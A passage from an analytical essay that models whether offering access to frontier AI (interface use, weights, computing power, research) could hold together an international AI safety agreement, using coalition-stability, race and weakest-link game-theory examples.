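Open-weight models appear to be catching up. AISI's internal tests put the lag of earlier open-weight models in cyber skills at 6 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks open-weight models can do doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both growth rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That extrapolation is risky because a developer that progresses partly by copying the leaders will slow down as it approaches them.

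A more important reason to expect the advantage to fade is that cheaper models are becoming good enough for more kinds of work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By contrast, they wrote, nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, for economically valuable work. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly suggested that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative.

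However, the lag has lasted for years. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and rose slightly to four months in early 2026. Better safeguards against distillation and the new chip rule may widen it further.

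A club also doesn't need to keep any model from outsiders forever, because members could get a new advantage with each release as long as the frontier keeps moving and outsiders stay behind. Both conditions will likely hold for at least the next few years, but the advantage will be worth less and less for routine work. A club that relies on it would have to offer members something for which the newest model matters.

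### A range for λ

The ranges below are estimates based on judgement, and they assume that every leading developer in the member countries denies outsiders access and that Chinese companies keep publishing weights. The last two columns apply the earlier formula for six countries, c ≤ 3 + 2(1−λ)g, where g is the value of what each partner contributes. With g = 1.5 and no leaks (λ = 0), all six countries signed.

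| Form of access | λ | Stable size if g = 1.5 | g needed for all six to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface, routine work | 0.8–0.95 | 3 | 7.5–30 |
| Use through an interface, security and other contests | 0.4–0.7 | 3 or 4 | 2.5–5 |
| Model weights | 0.6–0.85 | 3 or 4 | 3.8–10 |
| Computing power | 0.2–0.5 | 4 or 5 | 1.9–3 |
| Research knowledge | 0.5–0.8 | 3 or 4 | 3–7.5 |

The first three ranges come from the doubling formula with a lag of three to eight months. The assumed doubling time for the value of AI is two years or more for routine work, six months for contests, and about a year for weights, because weights serve a mixture of uses.

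The upper figure for computing power is based on Moonshot's forecast that it would release major models half as often. Countries with few chips of their own would lose more. The range for research knowledge is the least certain, because outsiders' ability to reach similar results doesn't show how much of the members' knowledge they have.

With g at 1.5, a club that offered only routine use of the leading models would attract no more countries than an agreement with no club. The formula treats the benefit as pooled research. If one country instead supplied access worth 7.5 to each other member, as in the previous section's example, a coalition of four would hold at a λ of 0.8, provided that the supplier stayed in. Access to frontier AI might also be worth far more than 1.5, and a higher value can make up for leakage, but at a λ of 0.8 the access would have to be worth five times as much as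 a benefit that didn't leak to have the same effect.

Computing power is the most promising benefit by this measure because outsiders have the most trouble replacing it. But it could also help a member break the agreement, so suppliers would probably want to keep the chips in data centers they could monitor and shut down.

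## Do symmetry and the payoff assumptions hold for frontier AI?

Linkage might fail even if outsiders could not replace frontier AI. Most of the climate models assume that countries are alike, that exclusion is credible and that one country's abatement can make up for another's. Frontier AI fits none of these assumptions well, although some of the differences make linkage easier.

### A few suppliers and many users

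A few countries build frontier models, and most only use them. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. One was that power over AI's development is very unequal, partly because the newest models need so much computing power.

Pooled research becomes more valuable as a club grows, but a finished AI model is worth roughly the same to a user whether five or fifty other countries have it. In the six-country example, a member that leaves a coalition of size c gains (c−1)(c−3)/2 on abatement. If it also loses access to a model with fixed value b, then b must be at least that large to keep the member in. With pooled research, it loses a contribution worth g from each of its c−1 partners, so g only needs to be at least (c−3)/2.

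| Countries in the full coalition | Value of supplied access needed (b) | Value of each partner's research needed (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 161.5 | 8.5 |

To hold twenty countries together, a country that leaves must lose 161.5 in total, whether it loses supplied access or the research of 19 partners contributing 8.5 each. But going from six countries to twenty requires supplied access to become more than 21 times as valuable, while an increase of less than sixfold is enough for each partner's research.

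These figures exaggerate the problem for AI because they are calculated as if every country gave up as much by signing as a frontier developer would. If a country that builds no frontier models loses 2 by signing, and its signature doesn't change what others do, access worth 2 makes up for the loss, however many countries sign. However, its signature does less to reduce the risk than a frontier developer's would. It mainly helps with enforcement, for example by keeping a banned project from moving there. Scher and colleagues list countries outside their proposed agreement among the actors that could cause it to fail.

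The supplier needs a different reason to sign, because it already has access. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that leading countries might share AI to increase their global market share. That is a reason to sell AI abroad, but not to accept a safety rule, and a supplier could sell to more countries if it didn't require them to sign anything. Its reason to join must therefore come from the safety agreement itself, especially the restraint of other countries that build frontier models.

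### Would a supplier carry out the threat?

In the Kyoto simulation, the country that members wanted to attract was also their most valuable research partner, so excluding it would have hurt them. With AI, the leader holds the benefit and most user countries have little research to withhold, so the leader would mainly lose revenue by excluding them.

The six-country example can show when that loss matters. Suppose one country supplies AI to the other five, and each user pays r for access and gains 7.5 from it after the payment. If one user refuses to sign, the supplier still receives r by serving it but loses r by excluding it, so exclusion considered in isolation never benefits the supplier.

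But if the other users concluded from this that they could keep their access without signing, they would leave the agreement until only three countries remained. The supplier, if it was one of the three, would then get 2 from abatement instead of the 8 it gets with five signatories, so it would exclude the first refuser as long as r was below 6. The members in the Kyoto simulation had only one country to attract, so giving in would not have encouraged others to refuse.

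This argument depends on users expecting one exception to lead to more. When the main nuclear suppliers made an exception for India, no member left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in response. A supplier that expects no member to leave will be tempted to make exceptions.

The United States has also reversed a restriction on AI hardware. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a license, and that summer it agreed to grant licenses in return for 15% of the revenue. This is only indirect evidence, because no safety agreement depended on the restriction, but it shows that lost sales can influence a government's decision even when the customer is in a rival country.

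Exclusion is harder to sustain when users can turn to alternatives such as Chinese open-weight models. The supplier then loses a customer, perhaps permanently, while the refuser loses little. Companies would bear most of the lost revenue, so they would have a reason to lobby for exceptions.

### When access is an advantage over others

Access to AI can make a country better off in absolute terms, for example through better medical software. It can also give a country an advantage over others, for example in cyberattacks or export markets. A purely competitive advantage disappears once everyone has it, which is why research clubs of competing firms can have hump-shaped payoffs.

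*Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) summarizes how a coalition's effect on outsiders influences its membership. If outsiders benefit as the coalition grows, as in climate agreements, it usually stays small. If they are harmed, as when exclusive research gives members' firms an advantage, they want to join, and most models predict a full coalition.

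A safety agreement linked to AI access would do both. To illustrate, suppose access has no absolute value, but each country that has it takes 1.5 from each country that doesn't. Adding this to the abatement payoffs gives the following:

| Coalition size | Member's payoff from abatement | Member's gain from rivalry | Member's total | Outsider's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | −1 |
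| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | no outsiders |

All six countries sign, although no country in the full coalition gains from the AI itself. A country that left would save 7.5 on abatement but lose 7.5 to its five rivals. The other members also want the sixth country to join, because its abatement is worth 4.5 to each of them, while admitting it reduces each member's advantage by only 1.5. If the advantage were worth more than 4.5 per outsider, they would keep the sixth country out.

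The top row shows a danger of this approach. When only two countries have signed, outsiders are worse off than with no agreement, and they may resist instead of applying to join. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' game, players often split into blocs along national lines, and the side that was losing the race used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. The climate models leave out such responses. The evidence from the game is the facilitators' recollections of what players did, which don't show how likely governments are to do the same.

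### The threat between rivals

A country that builds its own frontier models would lose little if it were denied access to another country's. Its rival can threaten to resume development instead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines when that threat can support an agreement between two countries to pause.

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. Both stop advancing their models but continue safety research, and both pay for monitoring. If the follower secretly resumed model development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes.

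The agreement becomes harder to sustain over time because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. After two years, a secret program would catch up in 5.7 months. The other country would then have less time to notice and respond, so deterring a secret program would take more monitoring. After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. That date depends on values that Gan chose for illustration.

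Like exclusion, restarting has to be a credible threat. In the main example, a country that discovers cheating restarts because it recovers 1.2 units of strategic value and loses only 0.8 to development costs and added risk.

Gan also tried a more dangerous scenario, in which an unrestrained race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than race, even after discovering that its rival had cheated, so its threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. A very high risk therefore makes an agreement more valuable but can also weaken the threat that enforces it.

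### What sharing does to a race

Access can also make winning less important to rivals. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B, as the technology spreads. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

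A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival if

(½ − x)(A − B) > c.

The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate. If c is larger than the left side, each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to.

The next table applies the formulas to an example with A = 10, c = 1 and x = 0.3. In the right-hand column, the winner shares more of the benefits, so B rises from 4 to 6.

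| What the countries do | A country's expected payoff if B = 4 | If B = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 | 8 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 7 |
| It alone keeps to the baseline | 4.8 | 6.2 |

With more sharing, a country no longer has a reason to accelerate against a cautious rival. Denying the extra benefit to a country that had accelerated would make accelerating alone even less attractive, lowering its payoff from 7.8 to 7.2. Each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to. The example also assumes that the winner loses nothing by sharing and keeps its promise to share after the race, when the loser may be unable to enforce it.

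Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is already a problem of trust. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race could provoke a war between great powers or lead to a loss of control. Countries that put survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate. If this argument is right, rivals need a way to verify each other's restraint more than a reward for it.

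### Which rival needs persuading?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one country can be ahead. Each country can race, or pause to take full precautions. A country that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both countries. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1−W, where W is the winner's advantage.

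In one possible outcome, which the paper calls Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused or both raced, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, the country behind matches the leader's pause only if its loss from a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times the value of a safe win. If it could expect 30% of the benefits after losing, that threshold would fall to 2.2. In both cases, the leader is willing to pause if the other country does too.

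Here the AI leader holds the benefit and the country behind needs persuading, so an offer of access goes in the right direction. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on chips that could enforce AI agreements, worried that the leader might be the one to refuse. In their model, each country gets 1 from an agreement. A country stays in if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (its chance of winning) < 1.

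If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a country joins only if its chance of winning the race is below 74%. A leading country with an 80% chance would refuse to join, because it would get 1.08 from racing and only 1 from joining.

The two models give different results because they describe different agreements. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader will probably still win after a joint pause, so it loses little by pausing. Aarne and Petrie's agreement preserves a balance of power, which requires the leader to give up its chance of dominance. Roussel and colleagues' model is therefore more relevant to a temporary pause, and Aarne and Petrie's to a lasting settlement.

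A side payment could solve the leader's problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing country could offer concessions. In the example, the leader needs only an extra 0.08. The trailing country expects 0.27 from a race and 1 from the agreement, so it could give up almost 0.73 and still prefer the agreement. In the Kyoto simulation, by contrast, the members could not afford to pay the United States to comply.

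The comparison partly reflects an assumption that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, and it makes the country that is behind look more willing to make concessions. That country would also have to offer something other than AI access, which the leader already has. A large country might offer access to its market.

Some concerns may be hard to settle with either payments or access. The facilitators of the AI race game came to believe that guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and nondemocratic governments was critical to a good outcome. They also reported that deception remained common after players made agreements.

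### When the least careful developer sets the risk

Some AI risks add up across developers, much as emissions do across countries, and Gan's model treats the risk of catastrophe this way. But in Abraham and colleagues' model, one country that accelerates is enough to impose the full cost on both. This is closer to a situation in which the least careful developer determines everyone's safety. If one developer released a model that could cause a pandemic, other developers' care would offer little protection.

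Caparrós and Finus studied public goods of this type, where the smallest contribution determines the benefit to all. Identical countries don't need an agreement, because a country that reduces its effort also reduces its own benefit and so can't free-ride on the others. If countries differ, the one that wants the least effort limits the benefit to everyone. Caparrós and Finus proved that no coalition that raises effort is stable without payments, but that at least one is stable with well-designed payments.

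Suppose five careful countries value each unit of care at 5 and one careless country values it at 1. Each country's benefit depends on the lowest level of care among the six, and its cost is half the square of its own level. Left alone, the careless country chooses a level of 1. The others match it because additional care would raise their costs without protecting anyone.

| Who makes an agreement with the careless country | Level of care | Total payoff of all six |
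|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 23 |
| One careful country | 3 | 51 |
| All five careful countries | 4.3 | 56.3 |

An agreement with one careful country leaves the careless country 2 worse off and its partner 6 better off, so the partner can afford to compensate it. The other four careful countries also gain 6 each without paying anything, and they have no reason to join because the agreement will hold without them. Countries therefore still free-ride, but now by leaving another country to pay the careless one.

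It also does much less damage, because one payer achieves 84% of the possible gain, compared with about a third in the original six-country example. Access to frontier AI could serve as the payment if it was worth more than 2 to the careless country, and its value would not have to rise with the number of signatories.

This helps linkage only if the supplier can identify the least careful developer and offer it something it lacks. A developer that is behind may be the most tempted to neglect safety and would also gain the most from better models. But an agreement that leaves it out achieves almost nothing, even if every other country signs.

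Uncertainty about others' costs is another difficulty. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2011) shows that when each participant knows only its own costs, even participants that start out alike reach an inefficient result. They can do better if they communicate before choosing their effort. Developers might therefore make some progress without any reward for joining if they disclosed their safety practices and what those practices cost.

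### When the reward adds to the danger

As with nuclear assistance, sharing AI capability can increase the risk that an agreement is meant to reduce.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models competing laboratories that share computing power, data and research. In the model, sharing brings both laboratories closer to deployment, which leaves less time for safety research. For example, if two years of safety research would give a 70% chance of a safe deployment, sharing that brings deployment forward by six months would lower the chance to 59% under the model's formula.

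Kapelko proposes that an intermediary arrange the sharing, charge a fee equal to the added damage it expects, and spend the money on safety research. Laboratories that avoided the fee would lose access to future deals. This is another threat of exclusion, and Kapelko assumes the intermediary would carry it out even though it would lose fees by doing so. The plan also backfires if too much of the research it funds makes AI more capable.

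Gan's results suggest that rewarding a rival with computing power would create a similar problem. At the start of a pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterrence would then require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement would be possible at Gan's main estimate of monitoring costs, but one would be possible if those costs were halved.

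Computing power, the benefit outsiders find hardest to replace, may therefore be the worst one to offer a rival with its own frontier developers, unless the supplier keeps control of the chips.

The danger of wider access can also make the threat to exclude countries that refuse to sign more credible. A supplier that believes such a country would misuse its AI has a reason to withhold it even if it loses sales. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as proliferation, to a model of the AGI race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. But fear of misuse also makes a supplier less willing to share its AI with countries that do sign.

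### Could safety research be the reward?

Safety research is less likely to increase the danger, but members benefit when outsiders use it. Research that makes abatement cheaper has the same weakness as a reward.

That benefit can be large. In the previous example, if members shared research that halved the careless country's cost of taking care, that country would choose a care level of 2 instead of 1 without any agreement, and each careful country's payoff would rise from 4.5 to 8. The members would want to give the research away, so a threat to withhold it would not be credible.

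Countries and companies may also place a low value on safety research because others receive much of the benefit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage while society receives the benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for countries, particularly when they think others are not taking comparable measures. A government reluctant to spend on safety is unlikely to accept a costly rule to obtain more safety research.

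There is still a good case for sharing it, because doing so would reduce risk whether or not it attracted anyone to a treaty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims to encourage researchers to share information, even with competitors where necessary.

Requiring safety research can also strengthen an agreement. In one version of Gan's pause, the follower has to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes the pause safer but doesn't benefit a country that breaks the agreement, so both have more reason to comply. The agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Gan notes that verifying the research would make monitoring more expensive, but the agreement would still last longer as long as the increase was no more than 27%.

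### Providing access in stages

A supplier could provide access gradually and stop if a country broke the rules, so each side would risk less at any one time. Scher and colleagues similarly propose phasing in the obligations in their treaty, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Suppliers could match each new obligation with better access.

Abraham and colleagues use a repeated game to show when this could work between countries that are both trying to build AGI. In each round, AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does, countries earn something from their progress so far. A country may hold back if doing so would earn it more before AGI arrives, even when the payoff from AGI itself gives it a reason to accelerate.

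In the earlier example with B = 4, accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected payoff by 0.2 once AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating also earns the country 0.5 more per round until then. The table shows how much access must be worth per round before AGI arrives to make holding back the better choice.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Value of access needed per round |
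|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 2.30 |

When AGI is probably far off, access has to make up for little more than the earnings a country gives up by not accelerating. Once AGI is close, few rounds of access remain, so each must be worth much more. Staged access is therefore most useful early, and it would need other support, such as verification, as countries approach AGI.
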